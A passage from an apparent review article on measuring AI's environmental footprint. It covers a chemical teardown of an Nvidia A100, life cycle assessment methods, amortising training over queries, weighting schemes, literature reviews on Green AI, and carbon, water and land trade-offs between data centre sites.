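To calculate mineral use and toxicity, an analyst needs to know what the hardware contains. Most studies take this information from databases of generic electronics. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) instead took apart an Nvidia A100, the GPU used to train many of the large models of the early 2020s. *More than Carbon*, their paper, covers all 16 European impact categories, while the earlier AI studies it reviews covered five at most.

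The researchers took broken GPUs given to them by cloud companies and separated them into the casing, heatsink, circuit board, power modules and main chip with its memory. Life cycle assessment databases give a chip's impact per square centimetre of silicon, so the researchers dissolved the packaging of some components in hot sulfuric acid and measured the silicon inside with a caliper. They then ground up everything except the casing, burned off the plastic at 500°C, dissolved the remains in acids and measured the amount of each element with a spectrometer. Factories waste some metal during production, so the researchers added an allowance for this, which was smaller for expensive metals.

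They used these results to assess two training runs. BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU-hours in France. They used an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 of 57 million GPU-hours in Iowa. They assumed that each GPU lasts three years, or 26,280 hours, running continuously at its rated 400 watts, so training GPT-4 would have used up the working lives of about 2,170 GPUs.

The table shows which stage of the life cycle contributed most in five of the categories:

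| Category | Training GPT-4 | Training BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Use, 96.8% | Use, 86.9% |
| Fossil resources | Use, 96.2% | Use, 98.5% |
| Eutrophication on land | Use, about 97% | Use, 90.1% |
| Minerals and metals | Manufacturing, 71.2% | Manufacturing, 85.1% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | Manufacturing, 94.5% | Manufacturing, 99.6% |

The GPUs' electricity use was the largest contributor in 10 of the 16 categories for GPT-4 and 11 for BLOOM. The paper is inconsistent about the rest. Its abstract says manufacturing dominates the other six for GPT-4, but its results section mentions a substantial manufacturing share in only four. For BLOOM, the results section lists five such categories, but manufacturing contributes only 37.5% of one of them, toxicity to freshwater life, barely more than disposal.

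These percentages don't measure how serious the impacts are, since manufacturing could cause 94.5% of a very small cancer risk. Falk and colleagues therefore divided each total by one person's yearly share of what they estimate the planet can sustain. By this measure, training GPT-4 used the yearly climate budgets of 11,522 people, the fossil resource budgets of 3,943, the cancer toxicity budgets of 708 and the mineral budgets of 678. Climate change was still the largest impact, although Falk and colleagues criticize researchers for "carbon tunnel vision". The cancer toxicity and mineral impacts were an order of magnitude smaller, but not negligible.

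### Copper and silicon

Within manufacturing, the main chip and its memory caused 82% of the climate impact, because making advanced chips takes a lot of energy. The heatsink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip, is 98% copper by weight and caused 80% of the mineral depletion and 91% of the cancer toxicity. A company could therefore reduce the GPU's carbon footprint by using cleaner electricity at the chip factory, but this would do little to reduce the effects of mining.

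Using measured amounts of metal instead of database values raised the result for minerals by 33% but the carbon footprint by less than 2%. Each GPU had a carbon footprint of 141 kg of CO2e, excluding the electricity used to run it. This is close to the 150 kg that Luccioni and colleagues had assumed for BLOOM. Falk and colleagues conclude that existing carbon estimates are fairly reliable.

This conclusion is too strong. The new data are much better evidence about metals than about carbon, because a chemical analysis can show how much copper is in a GPU but not how much energy the chip factory used. The researchers still relied on a database for the factory's energy use, and when they tried another database for the chip and its memory, the climate result differed by around 50%.

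The study also covers only the GPU card, not the server, cooling or building. Its water figure includes water used by power stations but not water used for cooling at the data centre. For GPT-4, 85.8% of that figure comes from using the GPUs. Other parts of the server also add to the demand for minerals. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an assessment of the project behind the AI model Moshi, found that GPUs and memory caused most of the manufacturing impacts, but making the power supplies also contributed to resource depletion.

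GPU lifespan greatly affects some impact categories and barely affects others. If the GPUs lasted one year instead of three, the cancer toxicity of a training run would roughly triple, because the same work would require three times as many GPUs, but GPT-4's climate impact would rise by only a few percent. Changing the power draw from 400 watts to 300 or 500 would change the climate impact by up to 25% and have almost no effect on cancer toxicity.

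### Including the rest of the service

Ligozat and colleagues described in 2021 what a complete assessment would include. The analyst first lists the tasks an AI service performs, from collecting data to answering requests, and every device each task needs, such as users' computers and sensors, network equipment, and servers with their cooling. The analyst then assesses the impact of producing, using and disposing of each device. Their example is a smart building that uses AI to save heating energy. The full impact of the smart thermostats counts because they are used only for this service, but only a share of the servers' impact counts because they also do other work.

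Their main concern was AI that is supposed to help the environment. To find out whether it does, they compare the whole application with and without AI:

Δ = LCA(with AI) − LCA(without AI)

The result is a list of differences, one for each impact category, and a negative number means an improvement. Suppose AI reduces a building's heating emissions by 500 kg of CO2e a year, while the thermostats and servers add 50 kg. The building's carbon footprint falls by 450 kg, but its impact on minerals rises because making the thermostats uses minerals.

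They then checked how researchers evaluate such applications in practice, using papers cited in a well-known survey of machine learning for climate change. About half contained no environmental evaluation, and none included the impacts of the AI service itself. Outside that sample, they found a study of smart thermostats that covered the devices' whole life cycle and concluded that the thermostats would nearly always save more energy than they used.

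The comparison assumes that nothing else changes, although people with lower heating bills may turn up the heat or spend the savings on flights. Ligozat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a consequential LCA for technologies that spread widely. The usual kind, an attributional LCA, assigns existing impacts to a product. A consequential LCA estimates what would change because of the product, such as new mines opening to meet demand. This estimate is more useful but less certain, because it depends on economic forecasts.

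### Spreading the impact of training over answers

Fernandez and colleagues want researchers to assess the whole life of a model instead of a single training run or answer. They propose this formula for the cost of one functional unit, such as a batch of answers:

Cost per unit = running cost + hardware time × manufacturing cost ÷ hardware lifetime + (experiments + training) ÷ number of units in the model's lifetime

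The impact of an AI model can be measured in energy, emissions, litres of water or other terms. Suppose that developing a model emitted 100 tonnes of CO2e and that each answer emits 0.1 grams, including its share of the hardware's emissions. If the model gives a million answers before its developer retires it, each answer's share of the development emissions is 100 grams. With a billion answers, that share falls to 0.1 grams, the same as the answer's own emissions, and with 100 billion it falls to 0.001 grams.

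In calculations for OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, emissions per batch depended heavily on how much people used the model until it had handled tens of billions of requests. A developer can't know how many requests a model will handle when releasing it, and outsiders often never find out. Two careful analysts could therefore publish very different figures for the same model only because they expect different numbers of users.

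Fernandez and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that analysts should study data centres and chips, which consume the resources. They reply that a GPU's footprint doesn't help a developer choose between two models. Another objection is that a full assessment is unnecessary when one stage accounts for most of the impact. Answering requests uses 60% of AI's power at Google and even more at Meta, so measuring that stage alone may be enough for a popular chatbot. They reply that training is still a large part of the footprint for models with fewer users, and that new methods keep shifting work between the stages.

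The results for the A100 provide a better answer to the second objection. Manufacturing the GPUs caused less than 3% of the climate impact of training GPT-4 but 71% of the mineral depletion, so an analyst who ignored manufacturing would get the carbon footprint nearly right but miss most of the mineral depletion. Fernandez and colleagues don't make this point, and their example covers only CO2e.

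### Missing data and shared machines

The biggest practical problem is that chip makers publish little about anything except carbon. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers the making of a board with eight H100 GPUs and is based on a study that an outside expert reviewed. It reports only greenhouse gases, which total 1,312 kg of CO2e, or 164 kg per GPU. Google's assessment of its TPUs, by Schneider and colleagues, also reports only greenhouse gases. Neither publication gives figures for water or metals, so analysts rely on generic databases.

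Fernandez and colleagues argue that missing data shouldn't stop anyone from doing a life cycle assessment, since averages and secondary sources can at least give a range. That is reasonable if the analyst publishes the range, because a single number based on guesses looks as precise as one based on measurements.

The databases have gaps and age quickly. Falk and colleagues used one from 2022 and left out the water used in disposal because the data contained an error. They also used version 3.0 of the European method, although version 3.1 dates from 2022 and, according to the Joint Research Centre, has new characterisation factors for six categories. The databases cover only legal disposal processes, but Ligozat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of electronic waste worldwide is not formally collected. The impact of scrapped GPUs is therefore probably higher than any of these studies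 suggest.

Even with perfect data, there is no single correct way to divide a shared machine's impact among its users. Suppose a server draws 300 watts when idle, one program adds 500 watts and another adds 100. Ligozat and colleagues would assign each program the power it adds and split the idle power equally, which gives 650 and 250 watts. Dividing the idle power in proportion to the power each program adds gives 750 and 150. Both methods add up to 900 watts, but the smaller program's figure is 67% higher under the first.

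The same problem explains most of the difference between the two estimates of BLOOM's GPU manufacturing emissions. Luccioni and colleagues estimated 3.64 tonnes and Falk and colleagues 5.8, even though Falk and colleagues used a slightly lower figure per GPU. Luccioni and colleagues assumed the GPUs would last six years instead of three, so they assigned less of the manufacturing emissions to each hour of training.

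### Combining everything into one score

It is hard to choose between two products using sixteen separate results, so the European method allows analysts to combine them into a single score. First they normalise each result, which removes the units, by dividing it by a reference value that is in effect an average person's share of the world's yearly total. Then they multiply each normalised result by a weight and add them up.

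The unofficial table in *Environmental impact categories* gives climate change a weight of 21.06%, water use 8.51%, land use 7.94%, and minerals and metals 7.55%. According to the European Commission's *Normalisation, weighting, and integration* (2025), each such weight combines a judgement of how important the problem is with a factor for how reliable the data are. The reliability factor is 0.87 for climate change and 0.17 for toxicity, which has a final weight of about 2%.

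Climate change thus counts about ten times as much as a toxicity category. Without the reliability factors, which reduce the weight of toxicity because the data on it are poor, climate change would count only about twice as much. For GPUs, this weighting would understate toxicity, one of the main impacts of manufacturing.

A single score can depend almost entirely on carbon, as the running example shows. The reference values are 8,100 kg of CO2e and 11,500 cubic metres of weighted water. On the more carbon-intensive grid, the job emitted 480 kg, which adds 480 ÷ 8,100 × 0.2106 = 0.0125 to the score. Its water use, weighted for scarcity, was 7.6 cubic metres, which adds 7.6 ÷ 11,500 × 0.0851 = 0.00006. Carbon contributes over 200 times as much as water, so a town with a water shortage would learn almost nothing about the job's water use from the score.

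Ligozat and colleagues object to single scores in principle. They quote an LCA textbook's view that there is "no scientific basis" for such scores, because any set of weights involves ethical choices. They are equally critical of a proposal to express all costs and benefits of an AI model in dollars. Someone who uses AI to protect wildlife wants to know how it affects wildlife, and a dollar total could obscure that effect by combining it with the cost of electricity.

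Supporters say a single score helps people make decisions, and they point out that the European weights came out of a long consultation. Someone choosing between two data centres will weigh carbon against water anyway, and published weights at least let others check how. This is a good argument for publishing a score alongside the separate results, but not in place of them.

The Commission is revising its method, which uses reference values based on 2010 data. Officials have proposed updating these values and adding categories for microplastics and for the effect of land use on biodiversity. They also want to show subtotals for human health, ecosystems and resources before the final score. When they asked for comments on removing the reliability factors, eight of the experts and organizations that responded opposed the idea and two supported it.

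## Which papers use which level, and why?

Few AI researchers have measured anything beyond energy and carbon. In their 2023 review of 98 papers, Verdecchia and colleagues found that 81 used energy efficiency, 20 used a carbon footprint, and only 9 looked at AI's wider impact on nature. How well these counts describe the field depends on how the reviewers found and sorted the papers.

### How the reviewers chose the papers

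On July 18, 2022, the reviewers searched Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science for papers whose titles contained "green" or a word beginning with "sustainab", as well as a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The search produced 190 candidates. The three reviewers divided these among themselves, about 63 each, and kept 16.

They then went through all the studies that cited those 16 papers or appeared in their reference lists, and did the same for the papers they added, a method called snowballing. This yielded another 82 papers in two rounds, after which nothing new turned up. Five out of six papers in the review came from citations rather than the search.

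The reviewers made up for a narrow search by snowballing. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning* (Henderson and colleagues, 2020) and *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge and colleagues, 2022) are two of the best-known papers on AI's carbon footprint. Neither has "green" or "sustainable" in its title, so the reviewers must have found them through citations. But researchers mostly cite work from their own community, so the reviewers could easily have missed a study of water or mining in a journal that AI researchers rarely read.

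A paper also had to cover software and the environmental sustainability of AI itself. The reviewers left out other reviews, editorials, papers not in English and anything without peer review. The peer-review requirement excluded companies' environmental reports.

### What the counts mean

The three counts add up to 110, not 98, because the reviewers could assign a paper to more than one level. They don't say how many papers used energy efficiency alone, but if every paper had at least one level, the number is between 69 and 78, or 70% to 80% of the papers in the review. The 17 papers that didn't use energy efficiency account for at least 17 of the 29 carbon and ecological entries, so at most 12 of the 81 energy efficiency papers also used another level. Those 17 papers can account for at most 17 of the 20 carbon entries, so at least three of the 81 also used carbon footprint.

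The reviewers had only one level for energy, so that level probably includes papers that report total electricity use rather than efficiency. The paper by Schwartz and colleagues that named the field doesn't fit any level well, because it counts operations rather than energy, carbon or water.

Sorting papers takes judgement, and although the reviewers discussed doubtful cases, they don't report how often two of them would have put the same paper at the same level. Some counts also differ slightly within their article. The results section lists five papers on estimating energy or carbon and four on emissions, while the discussion gives six and five. An error of one paper would barely change a count of 81, but it would change the ecological count by 11%.

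The article gives totals but not each paper's level. The levels in the examples below are based on what each paper measures and may differ from those the reviewers recorded.

### Hardware and generative AI

The reviewers limited their sample to software because they considered special hardware out of reach for most researchers. This may have excluded research on the impact of making hardware and reduced the number of papers counted at the ecological level. For example, Rojahn and Grum cite a 2022 paper by Gupta and colleagues for its accounting of embodied impacts, but that paper is not among the 98 in the sample.

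But the rule didn't exclude everything of this kind. The 98 papers include the life cycle study by Ligozat and colleagues, as well as *Sustainable AI* (2022), in which Wu and colleagues at Facebook counted emissions from manufacturing. The reviewers also included some hardware research, such as Abreu and colleagues' chip design paper, *VLSI Design of Tree-Based Inference for Low-Power Learning Applications* (2020). The rule's effect is therefore hard to estimate, but it probably doesn't change the ranking. Even with nine more papers on wider impacts, the ecological level would have 18 and still be the smallest.

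A bigger limitation is that the reviewers ran their search four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They list eight papers that focus on convolutional neural networks, used mostly for images, and only one on transformers, the design behind chatbots. Image data appeared in 42 papers and text in 22. The counts therefore mainly reflect how researchers measured image classifiers and other fairly small models. The studies of BLOOM's footprint and of the materials in the A100 came out after the search.

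### A saving of 115%

Of the 98 papers, 27 gave a percentage for the energy their method saved. Verdecchia and colleagues report a range from 13% to 115%, with 17 papers at 50% or more. A saving of 115% is impossible if it means a share of the energy used, because a method can't save more energy than was used. They nevertheless repeat the figure in the abstract of the journal version.

They attribute it to Zhang, Davoodi and Hu (2018), whose paper *Exploring Energy and Accuracy Tradeoff in Structure Simplification* presents a way to shrink neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, with weighted connections between them. The method deletes neurons whose outputs the rest of the layer can largely reproduce, then adjusts the remaining weights. The abstract gives the energy reduction as a ratio, "up to 11.50×", rather than a percentage.

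The calculation behind the ratio appears in a dissertation by Zhang (2019), *Towards Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems*. LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, needed 288.88 microjoules per image before the change and 25.11 afterwards. (A microjoule is a millionth of a joule.) Dividing the first figure by the second gives 11.50. To turn such a ratio into a saving:

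Saving = 1 − 1 ÷ ratio

For LeNet5, the energy saved is 1 − 1 ÷ 11.50, or 91%, of the old consumption. Dividing by the new consumption instead would give about 1,050%, so neither calculation produces 115%. The reviewers seem to have misread 11.50 times as 115%, which has the same digits.

Zhang tested four networks. For the layer chosen in each, these are the results:

| Network | What it recognizes | Energy per image before | Energy per image after | Ratio | Energy saved | Operations saved |
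|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | Handwritten digits | 288.88 µJ | 25.11 µJ | 11.50 | 91% | 82% |
| LeNet300-100 | Handwritten digits | 173.43 µJ | 31.02 µJ | 5.59 | 82% | 82% |
| CIFAR10 | Small colour images | 116.69 µJ | 97.37 µJ | 1.20 | 17% | 23% |
| CaffeNet | Photographs | 42,750 µJ | 23,900 µJ | 1.79 | 44% | 10% |

With the figure corrected to 91%, the largest saving in the review is the 97% that the reviewers give for Abreu and colleagues. The number of papers with energy savings of at least 50% is still 17 out of 27, since 91% is also above 50%.

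The 91% figure is a weak guide to what AI developers can save. Zhang and colleagues calculated the energy instead of measuring it on a chip, by counting arithmetic operations and memory accesses and multiplying each count by a published energy value. LeNet5 has only about 431,000 parameters, and 93% of them were in the layer that the researchers simplified. Fetching data from the main memory accounted for about 96% of the energy, so deleting most of that layer greatly reduced the total. The saving was less than half for CaffeNet, the largest of the four networks.

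LeNet5's accuracy also fell, from 99.10% to 97.26%. Zhang calls this drop negligible, but it means three times as many errors. Retraining the smaller network brought accuracy back to 99.01%.

Percentages in later reviews can be just as unclear. *Green AI: Systematic Review and Guidelines for Sustainability in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 review of 75 studies, lists "50–160% energy efficiency" as the benefit of choosing a model's settings carefully. A figure above 100% is possible if efficiency means output per kilowatt-hour. A 160% rise would then mean 2.6 times the output for the same energy, or 62% less energy for the same output. But readers can't tell whether the original studies all used the percentage that way.

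### Why researchers count operations or energy

Schwartz and colleagues made the most detailed case for measuring computation instead of environmental impact. They considered five measures, looking for one that would allow a fair comparison between models tested in different places, at different times and on different machines.

"Green AI" uses the number of operations, which anyone can calculate from a model's design. It rejects carbon emissions because local grids differ, and electricity use because it depends on the chip. Running time also depends on the chip, and on whatever else the computer is doing. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the machine, but models with the same number of parameters can do very different amounts of computation.

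This argument works well when the goal is to compare algorithms. If two researchers run the same model, the one with an old GPU in a country that burns coal shouldn't look worse than the one with a new GPU in Norway. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that an operation count omits the energy needed to move data between components.

Zhang's results show how much this omission can matter. Simplifying CaffeNet reduced its operations by only 10% but its energy by 44%, because most of the energy went into memory. Simplifying the CIFAR10 network reduced its operations by 23% but its energy by only 17%. A researcher who counted only operations would have concluded that the method worked better on the CIFAR10 network, although it saved a larger share of energy on CaffeNet.

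Some researchers measure energy for reasons that have little to do with the environment. Zhang wanted neural networks to run on phones and other small devices, and named memory, computing power and battery life as the obstacles. A phone's battery runs down equally fast whether wind or coal charged it, so a carbon footprint wouldn't help an engineer with this problem. In the 2023 review, 24 papers dealt with edge computing (running programs on or near small devices instead of in a distant data centre) and another 4 with mobile devices. The count of 81 therefore doesn't show that 81 research teams thought energy was the best measure of environmental harm.

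The design of the experiments probably matters too, although this is an inference the researchers don't make themselves. Just over half the papers, 51, proposed a solution, such as a more efficient algorithm, and 73 relied on laboratory experiments. The usual way to test a new algorithm is to run it and the old one on the same machine. Converting the energy results into carbon would take extra data, and the percentage saved would stay the same because both algorithms run on the same grid.

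Carbon is also unusually difficult to calculate in federated learning, which trains a model across many devices, such as phones, without collecting their data in one place. A researcher would have to know which grid each phone was charging from. All 13 federated learning studies in the 2026 review reported energy, but none reported a carbon footprint. The reviewers suggest this is because the carbon intensity of the electricity was unclear and inconsistent across the devices.

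### Why others measured carbon

Henderson and colleagues measured both energy and carbon because they wanted researchers to report them routinely. They considered accurate reporting essential for understanding machine learning's effect on the climate. Of the 100 papers they checked from a leading AI conference in 2019, only one measured energy and none gave carbon emissions.

"Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning" (Henderson et al., 2020) uses energy to compare algorithms and carbon to connect experiments to climate change. Henderson et al. thought that researchers would report more if it took less work, so they released the Experiment Impact Tracker, which records a program's energy use, estimates its emissions and produces a standard appendix for the paper. They also set up a ranking of algorithms by energy efficiency to encourage competition.

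Dodge and colleagues focused more on what a researcher can do about emissions. Someone who rents computers in the cloud can choose the region and the starting time, and can pause a job when the grid gets dirtier. None of these choices makes the model more energy efficient, so their effect appears only in a carbon footprint. They tested all three on Microsoft's cloud and found that region could make the biggest difference. They also argued that cloud companies should give customers the information they need to make these choices.

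The 2026 review misreports the work of Dodge and colleagues by confusing energy with carbon. It cites them for the claim that the energy needed for equivalent tasks ranges from 0.02 kWh in Norway and France to about 13,000 kWh in Australia and the United States. Moving a job to another country can change its emissions a lot, but the same machine would need about the same electricity. A 650,000-fold difference in energy almost certainly comes from comparing different jobs. Dodge and colleagues tested models ranging from small image classifiers to a language model with 6 billion parameters, which would explain the difference. The review also cites a more plausible figure from Shaikh and colleagues, who found that emissions from the same energy use can differ sevenfold between regions of the United States.

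Wu and colleagues said they chose carbon footprint because they wanted a complete picture of AI at Facebook, from data and algorithms to the hardware, including the emissions from making it. Their access to company records as employees probably made this possible, since academic researchers at the time had to estimate such data from outside. For instance, they found that most training workflows used only 30% to 50% of the GPUs' capacity. This matters for a carbon footprint that includes hardware, because an underused GPU spreads its manufacturing emissions over less work.

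### Why so few measured anything else

A few researchers have given reasons for going beyond carbon. Ligozat and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether AI that is supposed to help the environment really does. Other researchers' reasons for not going beyond carbon are harder to find, because researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose not to measure something.

Missing data probably explains much of the choice of level. In a 2020 article included in the review, Dhar complained that researchers lacked the tools and data to quantify even AI's carbon impact. Data on water and minerals are scarcer still, and often only companies have them. University researchers wrote 75 of the 98 papers without industry co-authors, and only 3 papers came entirely from companies.

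Other explanations fit the counts equally well. Many researchers may never have thought that computer scientists should measure water or minerals. Others may have known about them but worked on problems, such as battery life, for which they were irrelevant. Getting more papers on wider impacts would require companies to publish more if data are the obstacle, but better data alone won't help if researchers aren't interested. To find out, someone would have to survey the researchers, as Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia did to get details of training.

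### Has the balance changed?

The 2026 review offers the closest comparison with the older counts, though it recorded the metrics in each paper instead of assigning levels.

| | Verdecchia and colleagues | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 98 | 75 |
| Publication years | 2015–2022 | 2017–2024 |
| Environmental search words | "green", "sustainab*" | "green", "sustainable", "carbon emission", "energy consumption", "computation cost" |
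| Position papers | 12 | Excluded |
| Energy | 81 (83%) | 62 (83%) |
| Carbon | 20 (20%) | 23 (31%) |
| Wider impacts | 9 (9%) | Not counted |

The energy share is the same, but the carbon share is ten percentage points higher. Some of the increase may come from the search, since looking for "carbon emission" in titles finds more papers about carbon. The 2026 review also counted papers that gave only the carbon intensity of the electricity. With samples this small, the gap could also be due to chance.

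On the other hand, the older sample includes position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. Nine of the twelve dealt with emissions, policy or ethics, so many of them probably count towards its carbon share. Without the position papers, that share would probably be lower and the increase larger. Interest in carbon may well have grown, but the two reviews are too different to show by how much. They also cover six of the same years, so some papers may appear in both.

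Neither comparison covers water, land or minerals, because the 2026 review included only software and excluded hardware manufacturing. Its sample also ends in 2024, so it omits more recent work such as the multi-impact study of the A100 by Falk and colleagues.

Rojahn and Grum searched more broadly for their 2025 review. They retrieved 1,695 records, had two people screen each title and abstract, and included 103 studies. They sorted these by subject, again allowing more than one label per study: 46 on the life cycle of AI, 33 on definitions, 21 on measurement and 13 on hardware and infrastructure.

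The 46 life cycle studies and the 9 ecological papers of 2023 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a huge increase. Rojahn and Grum use "life cycle" both for the stages of a product's life and for stages such as developing, training and running a model. A paper that proposes a way to save energy during training can therefore count as a life cycle study even if it doesn't mention water or mining. Their search words covered energy, carbon and efficiency but not water, land or minerals. They looked for papers on water through citations, which added only seven studies across all subjects.

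There is some evidence that researchers now discuss more of the life cycle. In a check of 43 articles for 34 common life cycle terms, many articles from before 2020 used eight or fewer, while several from 2024 and 2025 used between 14 and 20. But mentioning a stage is easier than measuring its impact, and coverage is still uneven, with development appearing in 39 of the articles and disposal in 11.

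Definitions have changed more clearly. Rojahn and Grum's table quotes nine definitions of Green AI, from papers by Schwartz, Xu, Patterson, Chen, Martínez-Fernández, Tornede, Verdecchia and Bolón-Canedo, each with colleagues, and by Alzoubi and Mishra. It labels each one by its main emphasis. The labels often don't match the wording:

| Definition | What the quoted words mention | Rojahn and Grum's label |
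|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 2020 | Computational cost, resources | Energy, carbon |
| Xu, 2021 | Computational cost | Energy |
| Patterson, 2022 | Computing efficiency, model quality | Energy, carbon |
| Chen, 2023 | Environmental impacts | Energy, carbon |
| Martínez-Fernández, 2023 | Being environmentally friendly and inclusive | Energy, carbon |
| Tornede, 2023 | Energy efficiency | Energy |
| Verdecchia, 2023 | Natural resources | Energy, carbon |
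| Alzoubi and Mishra, 2024 | Energy, CO2e, environmental sustainability | Energy, carbon |
| Bolón-Canedo, 2024 | Environmental cost, carbon footprint | Energy, carbon, water |

All nine definitions have an energy label, seven also have a carbon label, and only one has a water label. Schwartz and colleagues get a carbon label although they rejected carbon as a measure, and Verdecchia and colleagues get the same one although their definition covers natural resources in general. The labels also don't show how the wording changed over time. All three definitions from 2020 to 2022 are about computation, while five of the six from 2023 and 2024 refer to the environment or natural resources. Nine definitions are too few to prove a trend, and a paper can meet a broad definition with narrow measurements. For example, most of the papers that Verdecchia and colleagues reviewed would satisfy their definition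 by measuring energy alone.

Marmouzi, Oumaira and Ajana El Khaddar (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Green and Sustainable AI*, describe a similar change in the research itself. They write that researchers pursued accuracy above all else until 2018, turned to efficiency from 2019, and took up water-efficient cooling and the life cycle of hardware in 2025 and 2026. Their review covers 49 studies, the most recent from January 2026.

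Their sample can't show how common each kind of measurement is, however, because they chose studies partly by what those studies measured. They excluded papers without results such as a reduction in kilowatt-hours or CO2, and papers that didn't name the hardware. A study of the minerals in a GPU might have failed the first criterion, depending on how strictly the reviewers applied it. To find out whether the balance has shifted, someone would have to apply the same search and definitions to papers from before and after 2022.

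## Can the three levels disagree about which system is greener?

Yes. The same job can have a smaller carbon footprint in one data centre and use less energy and water in another.

### The same job at two sites

At site A, the servers use 1,000 kWh for the job in the running example. Site B has older chips that need 1,100 kWh for the same work, but its grid runs on hydropower. That grid emits 50 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and generating each kilowatt-hour consumes 6 litres of water. Both sites have a PUE of 1.2 and use 0.2 litres of cooling water for each kilowatt-hour the servers use.

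Site B uses 1,100 × 1.2 = 1,320 kWh of electricity in total, which causes 1,320 × 50 = 66,000 grams, or 66 kg, of emissions. Cooling takes 1,100 × 0.2 = 220 litres of water and electricity generation takes 1,320 × 6 = 7,920 litres, for a total of 8,140 litres.

| | Site A | Site B | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,200 kWh | 1,320 kWh | A |
| Carbon footprint | 480 kg | 66 kg | B |
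| Water | 2,000 litres | 8,140 litres | A |

Site B uses 10% more electricity and four times as much water, but emits 86% less.

The inputs are hypothetical but realistic. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists figures for Microsoft's data centres around the world. PUE ranges from 1.11 in Wyoming to 1.43 in India, and cooling water use ranges from zero in India to 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour in Indonesia. Generating the electricity consumes between 1.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in Texas and 9.5 in Washington State. Site A's 1.5 litres for electricity generation is close to Ireland's figure, and site B's 6 litres matches Sweden's.

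Site B's advantage on carbon is secure, because its grid would have to emit more than 364 grams per kilowatt-hour to erase it. The result for water is less certain, since estimates for hydropower vary widely. Most of the water that hydropower consumes evaporates from reservoirs, and when a reservoir also supplies farms or prevents floods, analysts have to decide how much of that evaporation to attribute to electricity. A UN University report from June 2026 implies about 21 litres per kilowatt-hour for Sweden, over three times the figure Li and colleagues use. At that rate, site B would use about 28,000 litres for the job. It would use less water than site A only if its figure were below 1.35 litres per kilowatt-hour.

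Weighting by scarcity can reverse the result for water. With the scarcity factors used earlier for site A, its 2,000 litres count as 7,600. Site B's 8,140 litres count for less than that if its factor is below 0.93, which is plausible in a rainy region. Iglesias Blanco, Heredia and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across Europe in *GreenDirector*. The Nordic countries consume the most water per kilowatt-hour, up to 29 litres, but their weighted impact is close to zero because water is plentiful there. Georgia, Turkey, North Macedonia and Spain have the highest weighted figures.

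The European Union's single score, which combines all impacts, would favour site B however dry its region was. Site B's water would need a scarcity factor of about 180 to cancel out the site's carbon advantage, and the scale stops at 100.

### Carbon, water and land by energy source

The two sites differ mainly because of their power stations. Attenni, Moawad and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land-Use Footprints of Cloud Workloads*, collected typical figures for each energy source. These are the main ones, with land converted to square centimetres:

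| Source | Carbon (g/kWh) | Water (litres/kWh) | Land (cm²/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 11.5 | 0 | 607 |
| Nuclear | 12 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Hydropower | 24 | 17 | 65 |
| Solar | 39 | 1.4 | 165 |
| Biomass | 485 | 1.1 | 2,907 |
| Gas | 490 | 1.1 | 116 |
| Coal | 820 | 1.8 | 100 |

Some low-carbon power uses little water. Wind farms use none to run, though they spread over a lot of land, most of which farmers can still use. The Stockholm International Water Institute's *The essential drop to reach net zero* (2022) lists wind and solar panels as the only possible exceptions to the rule that energy production needs significant water. Nuclear power emits little carbon and uses little land but needs about as much water as coal, although the table doesn't cover radioactive waste.

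The table omits some large differences because Attenni and colleagues averaged the figures when their sources listed several versions of a technology. A single row for biomass, for example, may cover both waste and crops grown as fuel.

The water figure for biomass also covers only the running of the power station. *The consumptive water footprint of electricity and heat* (2015) includes the fuel supply and gives 50,000 to 500,000 cubic metres per terajoule, or 180 to 1,800 litres per kilowatt-hour. Biomass therefore uses less water than coal at the power station but far more when the analysis includes the fuel supply.

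### The UN University report

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), from the UN University's water institute, is the most detailed attempt to compare AI's carbon, water and land footprints. It multiplies electricity use by a separate factor for each. The carbon factor depends on the mix of power stations. The water factor covers generating the electricity and cooling the power stations, and the land factor covers energy infrastructure, reservoirs and fuel extraction.

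Their world averages follow from an example in the report, an AI-generated image that takes 2.9 watt-hours, 1.22 grams of CO2e, 28.6 millilitres of water and 0.45 cm² of land. Dividing by the energy gives about 421 grams, 9.9 litres and 155 cm² per kilowatt-hour. The totals for data centres come from the same averages:

| | All data centres, 2025 | AI only, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI only, 2030 |
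|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 93 TWh | 945 TWh | 378 TWh |
| CO2e | 189 million t | 40 million t | 399 million t | 158 million t |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 0.9 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | 3.7 trillion litres |
| Land | 6,900 km² | 1,400 km² | 14,500 km² | 5,744 km² |

The AI columns assume that AI's share of data centre electricity doubles from about 20% to 40%.

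The report's main finding is that low-carbon electricity does not always have a small water or land footprint. Switching from coal to bioenergy reduces the carbon footprint by 72% on average, but makes the water footprint more than 30 times as large and the land footprint 100 times as large. Brazil relies heavily on hydropower, and its electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average but water and land footprints nearly three times the average. Hong Kong's electricity has a carbon footprint 43% above the average but water and land footprints well below it.

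In a press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), Aczel said the team was surprised by how often the choices that look greenest for carbon turn out worse for water or land. But according to the report, electricity in the United States, the country with the most data centres, is below the world average on all three measures, by 18% for carbon and at least 43% for water.

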